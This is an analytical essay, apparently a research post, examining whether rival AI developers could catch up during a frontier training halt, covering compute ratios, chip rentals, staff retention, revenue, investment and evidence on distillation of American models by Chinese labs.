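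Renting changes the ratio again. If American companies own 80% of the world's chips and Chinese companies own 5%, the American advantage is sixteenfold. If the Chinese companies also rent 3% of the world's chips from American owners, they can use 8% and the Americans 77%, and the advantage falls to just under tenfold. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has published a good estimate of the rented share, but they show that a ratio of nine or ten and a ratio of sixteen can describe the same chips. The ratio of chips in use is the better guide for a halt, because a developer can train on rented chips just as it does on its own.

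US export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but have let them rent the same chips abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, renting is the main way Chinese companies get American computing power, and most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia. In one 2025 case, four engineers carried their training data on hard drives in their suitcases from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers.

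The ratio in production is much larger, at about 50. Production matters because a halt lasting several years would give Chinese companies time to build up their own supply. Their main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei, China's leading chip designer, in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Export policy could change the balance faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so that would be three times what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and more than China could make before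 2028 or 2029. Washington approved sales of the H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off.

Total computing power matters more for research in general than for building one flagship model. RAND compares chips to production lines, since a country with few of them can still make one excellent product but not many at once. A Chinese developer could match an existing model by putting most of its chips into a single large run, but it would have few left for the experiments that show how to build the next one.

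### Whether idle chips would change hands

Large amounts of compute can move from one developer to another within weeks. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own use, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic was to receive the capacity during May and June, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

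SpaceX then agreed to rent Google another 110,000 chips from October for $920 million a month. It also has a smaller deal, worth $150 million a month, with the start-up Reflection AI. In the two big deals, compute moved from a follower to leaders because the leaders could pay the most. Under a halt, it would have to move the other way. A small developer can also rent from SpaceX, as Reflection AI does, but at Google's price $150 million a month would rent only about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

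These prices reflect a shortage. Google's deal works out at about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, about three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on contracts signed in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the shortage, and a rise of about 30% in rental prices by May 2026, mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic. If they stopped training and gave up chips, rental prices would presumably fall, and followers could afford to rent more chips.

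Companies that stopped training might not give up their chips. Cloud contracts often run for about five years, and the companies would still have to pay, so OpenAI could not simply return its chips to Oracle or Microsoft and save the money. But Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is unusually easy to leave, and Google could move DeepMind's chips to its own cloud business without ending any contract.

The leaders could also use their chips to serve their existing models. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote that the Colossus capacity was for this purpose, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Amazon has said that it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. If OpenAI switched all of its R&D compute to serving users, its serving capacity would roughly double, and at current demand it could probably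 sell most of the added capacity. So I expect the leaders would keep most of their chips in the first months of a halt. This could change once followers had comparable models and began to take the leaders' customers.

Even a small transfer of the leaders' idle R&D compute would matter to the followers, because they start with so little. A tenth of it is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

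New chips could matter more than old ones. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the world's stock would double or triple in 2026, adding 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 9 million of those if they quadrupled their compute again. Any that they no longer wanted would go to other buyers, since new chips would not be tied up in existing leases. But chipmakers might produce less if two of their most important customers stopped expanding, so the followers would not necessarily get all 9 million.

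### What a follower would need to use them

A developer's software has to suit its chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* finds that many of the top American and Chinese developers have trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google use TPUs. OpenAI's chips are almost all from Nvidia, so most followers could use them quickly. About three-quarters of Google's compute is in TPUs, and about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, is in Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Followers therefore already know how to use perhaps half of the three leaders' compute. They could use the other half too, since Anthropic trains on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but a developer new to those chips would first have to rewrite and test much of its software.

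Chinese chips are harder to use than Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers also need more Chinese chips to do the same work. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with more power and a more complicated network. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its computing capacity.

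Some Chinese companies say they have already overcome these problems. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a Chinese follower can run a large cluster without Nvidia, but one at most a tenth the size of the largest American clusters.

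Meta and SpaceXAI face none of these obstacles. They already run two of the four largest sites in the June data, mostly with Nvidia chips. They could take over a leader's idle data centre as quickly as Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

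## How concentrated researchers and money are, and whether they would move

To use an idle data centre, Meta or SpaceXAI would also need money and researchers who know which experiments to run. Both can move more freely than chips, because researchers can resign from a company that has stopped training and investors can put new money into one that hasn't.

### Counting the researchers

Companies report how many people they employ but rarely how many of them do research. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes both figures from the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

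Many of these people work in sales, recruiting or accounting. Anthropic classed 56% of its employees as technical in a workforce study summarised in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. That is about 3,000 people at its September size. If OpenAI has the same mix, it had about 2,500 technical employees in March and would have 4,500 at its planned size, which puts the total for the two companies at roughly 5,500 to 7,500. The number of researchers must be lower, because technical staff also include the engineers who keep Claude and ChatGPT running for customers.

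Google DeepMind is harder to compare with them because Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts only the staff of the main AI division at companies with other lines of business. DeepMind can rely on Google's support staff, so its headcount looks small beside OpenAI's, which includes such roles. The count also misses anyone who works on AI elsewhere in Google. Outsourcing skews comparisons too, since a company that uses contractors to grade training data has fewer employees than one that does the grading itself.

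Author lists on technical reports come closer to naming the people who did the work, but each company has its own rules about credit. The 2023 paper that introduced Meta's Llama model lists 14 authors, which probably leaves out some of the people who collected the data or ran the chips. If a company credits everyone who had any part in a model, its list will overstate how many people did the main work.

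Among the followers, the best figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $72 million in the first six months. Anthropic spent $489 million in the third quarter of that year. Per quarter, Anthropic spent about 30 times as much as MiniMax and 14 times as much as Z.ai.

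The difference in headcount was probably much smaller. Assuming each employee cost these companies $100,000 to $200,000 a year, MiniMax had 300 to 600 people and Z.ai had 700 to 1,400. Anthropic was also much smaller then. It tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and in 2025 it may have had only two or three times as many people as Z.ai. The leaders' advantage in staff therefore seems much smaller than their advantage in chips, and part of it seems to come from paying more per person.

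Headcounts also leave out the growing share of research work done by AI agents. By August 2026, agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every human hour. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. An hour of an agent's work may contribute far less than an hour of a good researcher's, and Anthropic cautions in its study that more code is not necessarily better code. But because agents run on chips, research labour becomes concentrated in the same places as compute as agents do more of the work, and a researcher who leaves for a small developer can take less of that labour along.

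The agents also make experienced people more valuable. Waiting for a human to respond takes up about 80% of the time in Anthropic's interactive Claude sessions. Beginners' share of the company's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. Followers could easily recruit the beginners Anthropic turns away, but those recruits would not know how a leading lab works.

### What it costs a researcher to leave

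Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 each, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of this was stock. The rest, about $115,000 per employee, covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

Companies trying to catch up have offered individuals more than that. The French article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* recounts that in 2025 Sam Altman claimed Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and that OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to persuade its staff to stay. Altman was competing with Meta for those people, so his figure should be treated with some caution. Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind, and in competitive cases it offered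 top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock.

Leaving Anthropic is expensive because employees earn their shares gradually by staying. On 30 June 2026, the company's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion, but holders could exercise only about half of that, IBTimes UK reports. The other $48 billion averages roughly $9 million per employee, though early employees and recent hires hold hugely different amounts. Anyone who resigned would presumably lose most of the options they could not yet exercise. To hire a hundred employees with average holdings and cover their losses, a rival would need about $900 million, nearly three times MiniMax's total spending over nine months. Meta could pay that, but most other followers could not.

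A halt would weaken this tie only if the share price fell very far. Employees' options let them buy shares at an average of $2.89, and Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, so the average option would still be worth something after a 90% fall. During a short halt, most people would probably wait, since their shares would keep vesting. During a longer one, they could gradually sell. Data from the share-tracking company Hill.com, reported by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (2026), suggest that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million. People with that much money can afford to leave, but it would be hard to recruit them by offering more.

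Some researchers would stay with their company out of conviction. Anthropic reportedly asks applicants how they would react if it stopped its AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One applicant said he would not be happy. Anthropic could also give its researchers other work. Its employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025.

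People leave the labs even without a halt. The research firm SignalFire looked at people whom the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic was losing about a tenth of these employees each year and OpenAI nearly a fifth. At the same rates, about 750 technical employees would now leave the two companies each year, nearly as many people as Z.ai probably employed in 2025. The true figure may be lower, because leaving has become much more expensive.

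Much of this movement was between leading developers. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If a halt bound all three, anyone who wanted to keep training frontier models would have to go elsewhere. The obvious alternatives would be Meta and SpaceXAI, which can afford to hire them and don't require a move abroad. Chinese developers would probably gain far fewer of these people, at least directly.

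### How long new entrants took

Three companies have built competitive models after a fresh start. The table places their models on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI).

| Company | Start | Competitive model | Time taken | Position on the ECI | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | About three years | Set the record | $433 million of spending in 2023 |
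| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About two years | 0.6 points below the record | Colossus 1, about 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Meta's new lab | Summer 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About ten months | 9 points below the best model on 1 May | About a million H100-equivalents for the whole lab |

Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers taking what they knew to a new company. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and launched Claude in early 2023, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A year later they had the best model on the index. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's 2023 spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent that much about every four days.

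xAI got almost as far in less time, but it had to build Colossus 1 to do so. Meta already had data centres and a long record in AI. It had also lost 11 of the 14 authors of its Llama paper by August 2025, when it was spending heavily to hire people from its rivals. Altman conceded that a few great people had joined Meta from OpenAI, but said that none of the best had. Muse Spark made Meta the best of the followers for a while, although it was still almost eight months behind OpenAI. Meta's money bought a place among the followers within a year, but not the lead.

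These are success stories, so they make entry look easier than it is. Mistral, a French company that former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023, has never led the index either. All three entrants could also learn from the leaders, which newcomers during a halt could not do for long.

Departures would matter little in a halt of a few months, because the halt would end before a follower's new researchers had produced a competitive model. Over a year or two, former employees of the leaders could help Meta or SpaceXAI substantially. A new company would probably need longer, and far more money than Anthropic did.

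### Who earns the money

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View of about $175 billion for all generative AI in June. If the two companies' combined rate rose steadily from about $55 billion at the end of March to the August figure, it was between $80 billion and $90 billion in June, or about half of the total. Dividing the August figure by the June total gives a higher share, 60%, because the two companies grew quickly between those months.

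Differences in accounting make this share even less certain. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only what the cloud company passes on to it. The August total also relies on press reports, although later accounts support Anthropic's part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, which is close to the $65 billion reported for July.

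Other ways of counting make revenue look more concentrated. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* puts the two companies' share at 89%, but only among 34 leading start-ups, a group that excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. You and Bye note that every other company whose main business is developing models had revenue of less than $1 billion a year when last reported.

China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have revenues only on the order of a billion dollars. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but these figures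 show that a company behind the leaders can win many users without earning much from them.

Investors' money is at least as concentrated. OpenAI raised $110 billion in a single round in early 2026. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its November stock-market listing and a private share sale brought in more than $107 billion, a small part of which went to its founders. For comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai together were spending about $1 billion a year in 2025.

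Not all of this money is venture capital. Public shareholders bought most of the shares in Anthropic's listing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the buyers in the company's private sale. Some of the money also went to companies other than the leaders. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own listing in June, though it also has a rocket business to fund.

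### From revenue to compute to better models

A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce an even better model. At first, investors have to pay for most of the compute. In 2023, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, about 60% of its revenue. Its customers can now pay for the chips it uses, while investors help finance the next expansion.

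The Chinese followers were still at the earlier stage in 2025, when MiniMax spent more than three times its revenue on compute and Z.ai about seven times. They depend on investors in a way that Anthropic no longer does, so a change in investors' expectations would affect them sooner.

During a training halt, more compute would no longer lead to better models. The leaders could still sell their existing models, and You and Bye think that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow, because many potential customers have yet to adopt AI. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion and progress then stopped in August 2027, You and Bye would still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually.

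If Anthropic stopped releasing models, most of its customers would have little reason to leave unless a rival offered something better or much cheaper. OnlyCFO points out in *Anthropic’s S-1* that, according to the company's filing, models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last three of those months. But customers move to the newest model because it is available, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue without new releases.

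Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how customers react when a company's models weaken relative to its rivals'. Mowshowitz thinks this happened to Anthropic and blames it for the company's slower growth that quarter, but revenue still rose by 45% in three months. If the leaders halted, followers would take perhaps four to eight months to catch up, and the leaders' revenue would probably keep growing during that time, though more slowly than it does now.

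A long halt would be harder on their finances. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, and about half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That comes to more than $100 billion a year, compared with revenue of $67 billion a year. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

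If its revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would fall short by around $40 billion a year. With roughly $230 billion in hand after its listing, it could cover that shortfall for more than five years. So it could afford to keep idle chips, but shareholders might not tolerate the waste for that long. Renting the chips to followers would be an obvious way to recover some of the cost.

### Whether customers would switch

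Anthropic's customers pay mostly for what they use. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many of the large ones have no long-term contract, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic could therefore lose a good deal of its income if a few customers left. Some might switch to a follower before it had caught up, because they expected it to have the better model soon and wanted to avoid moving in a hurry.

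If the followers captured a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's August revenue each month, they would gain about $10 billion a year, roughly as much as China's six leading AI companies earn from AI. But they would gain that much only if customers paid them as much as they had paid the leaders. Customers who switched to a cheap Chinese model would save most of that money. And when a developer releases an open-weight model, other companies can run it and charge for the service, so the developer may earn nothing. The leaders could therefore lose a lot of revenue without the followers gaining enough to pay for a frontier training run.

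### Whether investors would back the followers

Companies behind the frontier would look like a good investment if the leaders could no longer improve their models. But investors might also expect governments to extend the halt to any company that reached the frontier, which would make it risky to fund research beyond that point.

The fear that the halt will widen should discourage followers from passing the leaders much more than from catching up with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower can spend $10 billion to match the leaders' last models and expects to earn $15 billion from selling the result. It can then spend another $10 billion on a better model, which would bring in $30 billion, or nothing if the halt has reached the follower by then. The first investment is worth making even if the halt is certain to widen later, but the second is worth making only if the chance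 of that is below two-thirds. So investors who expect the halt to widen might still fund followers to catch up, in which case the standstill would last no longer than otherwise, but progress after it would be slower.

Anthropic's listing came two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, and buyers paid more than the company had planned to ask, even though technology shares were falling. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a commitment to slow down only if the rest of the industry does, so the buyers had no particular reason to expect Anthropic to stop. Estimates of its value had fallen from about $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the decline to a company briefing on its finances and a drop in the stock market.

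Chipmakers might be more eager than other investors to fund followers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom make money whoever buys their chips, and they have already invested in Anthropic, a large buyer. If the leaders stopped expanding, the chipmakers would need other customers, and they could lend to followers or invest in them to help them buy chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier, but its example is Anthropic, whose revenue was growing unusually fast. A follower with little revenue would find it harder to borrow.

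Meta doesn't need this help, because it can pay for chips and researchers from its advertising revenue. Its managers would have to decide for themselves whether the halt was likely to reach Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has shown he is willing to spend heavily to catch up.

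## What followers gain from having leaders ahead of them

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' chips, possibly because copying saves them a lot of work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls this *drafting*, after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to meet less wind and keep the same speed with much less effort. In AI, the term covers every way that followers advance with fewer resources because leaders went first.

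After a halt began, followers could keep learning from the leaders' last models until their own models were as good. After that, they would have to find further improvements on their own.

### Ideas, methods and staff

The easiest thing for followers to copy is the knowledge that an idea works. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company was also considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design at the time. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet, and he did not need OpenAI's methods to see that.

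AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how far imitators can get with only a rough description. A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. DeepMind published those only on the day the team's own paper came out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that the team came fairly close within seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. But it trained on only 64 chips, which a university can afford, and nobody could do the same with a frontier language model on that budget.

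Reasoning models spread just as fast. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess. Epoch also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

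A follower saves more work if it also learns the details. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a secret method often fits into a few sentences, or even one. She adds that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. Methods also leak without anyone changing jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.

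Even a follower that knows a method perfectly doesn't immediately catch up with the leaders. It still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving their models in the meantime. The leaders would stop improving theirs during a halt, so the follower wouldn't fall further behind while it trained.

### Second-hand data

Developers teach reasoning and programming largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires tasks that a computer can grade, such as a broken program with tests that pass once the model has repaired it. A task and its surrounding software are called an *environment*. The leading companies pay high prices for the newest environments and datasets, which vendors often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two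 identical labs, one of which waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price. The lab that waits gets the same training results and has money left for other work.

The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, but the saving could matter a lot. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress in AI software may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a follower that buys good data cheaply would get much of what the leaders' research produced.

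Chinese start-ups seem to benefit less from this market than one might expect. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, reports that the country has no equivalent of Scale or Mercor, American companies that pay experts to write and grade training data. One team had tried Chinese vendors and found their data too poor to be worth the time. The blog describes distillation mainly as a substitute for the data these labs can't buy.

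### How distillation works

In distillation, a stronger model (the *teacher*) produces the material from which a weaker one (the *student*) learns. A developer who wants its model to repair software better could proceed like this:

1. It writes many requests to repair faulty programs and sends them to the teacher.
2. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running each program and keeping only those that pass their tests.
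3. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts similar tasks itself.

When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, they trained the student model on the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible output. A company that buys access to Claude or ChatGPT gets only the finished text, which carries less information.

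Even so, the text can save a lot of computing. A model that learns a hard skill by trial and error may fail many times before it produces a solution worth learning from, and the teacher's developer has already spent the computing on those failures. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the student's developer can also aim its requests at particular skills.

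Distillation can't copy a whole model. The student needs broad knowledge from its own pre-training before the teacher's answers are much use, and according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the result depends partly on how much compute the student's developer has. The last step, reinforcement learning, also takes a lot of compute. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them uses most of that compute.

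Many companies use distillation openly. Google, for example, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model against its terms of use.

### What the experiments show

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment on its own reasoning model, R1. It used about 800,000 of R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses at any given moment. R1 has many more in total, so it is larger than the table suggests.

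| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A small model can evidently learn to work through a familiar type of problem more easily than it can absorb a large body of knowledge. The table doesn't show the students' scores before the training, but a study published in July and reported by Hindustan Times found that one small DeepSeek model scored 14.6% on a mathematics test before distillation and 45.8% after it.

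How much compute this saved depends on the test. An ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. These figures differ too widely to give a reliable estimate of the compute saved for general capability.

An outside company would also find distillation harder than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could use its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of their models' reasoning. The experiment also started from finished Qwen models, whose pre-training Alibaba had already paid for.

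Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a broader test. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. For models of equal size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the final run used about a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one of the techniques involved, so it reduced that compute by at most a factor of six. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to produce the synthetic data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of GPU hours, including some on the Frontier supercomputer.

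OpenAI's small models are a third indication. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do much worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. That seems fair, though the three cases measure different things (parameters, tokens and test scores) and none involves a follower distilling a rival's frontier model.

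### What Anthropic says it found

Most of the evidence on what followers do comes from the companies that accuse them. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had carried out more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

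Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 needed only about 4 billion, so that was enough to improve a model noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

The cases Anthropic reported in September were much larger. Five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which focused on software engineering and long tasks, and adds that Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes the earlier ones were, they contained between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

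Anthropic can count requests, but it can't observe what the other companies did with the answers. It also wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious. American officials support its account. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in targeted campaigns. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire recounts a White House statement that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data it took illicitly from American labs.

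Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese government responded to the accusations in late July by accusing American companies of copying Chinese models and threatening trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026).

Outsiders can see some traces of distillation, but they are hard to interpret. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. This could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers, or just that the web now contains many of them. Researchers also compare the words that different models overuse, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. People have used a similar argument to suggest that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

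### What followers spend on experiments

Company accounts provide evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. If followers can skip many of the experiments that leaders have to run, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on the final training runs of the models they release than the leaders do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this share at OpenAI and at the two Chinese companies that published detailed accounts.

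| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, and it was also the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's February account. Z.ai looks much like OpenAI.

MiniMax's higher figure depends largely on one product. Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost from the size of each model, the price of chips and how fully the chips were in use. For MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, the result could lie anywhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. (That is somewhat too low, because the research behind Hailuo still counts in the total.)

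Three companies would be too few to settle the question even with exact figures. The share of R&D compute spent on final runs is also a weak test of copying, because a follower that saves money by copying may spend it on other experiments, which would keep the share low. The accounts do rule out the idea that these companies merely wait for a recipe to follow. Both spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute outside the final runs, much of it presumably on learning what worked at their own scale. If the leaders stopped, these companies would not have to learn how to do research from scratch.

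### How many months distillation is worth

The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. As ChinaTalk summarises it, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute uses evidence such as the R1 experiment to estimate that the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measures.

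The 13 months agree with a simple calculation. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together these make the leaders' *effective compute*, the compute adjusted for better methods, grow twelvefold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the chips and equally good methods is where the leader was when its effective compute was 16 times smaller. If $R$ is the leaders' advantage in chips and $G$ is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, then

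$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

With $R = 16$ and $G = 12$, the lag is 13.4 months. Distillation would have to make each of the follower's chips do the work of almost four to recover 6.5 of those months. That is within the several-fold saving that the experiments suggest, and below Olmo 3's upper limit of six.

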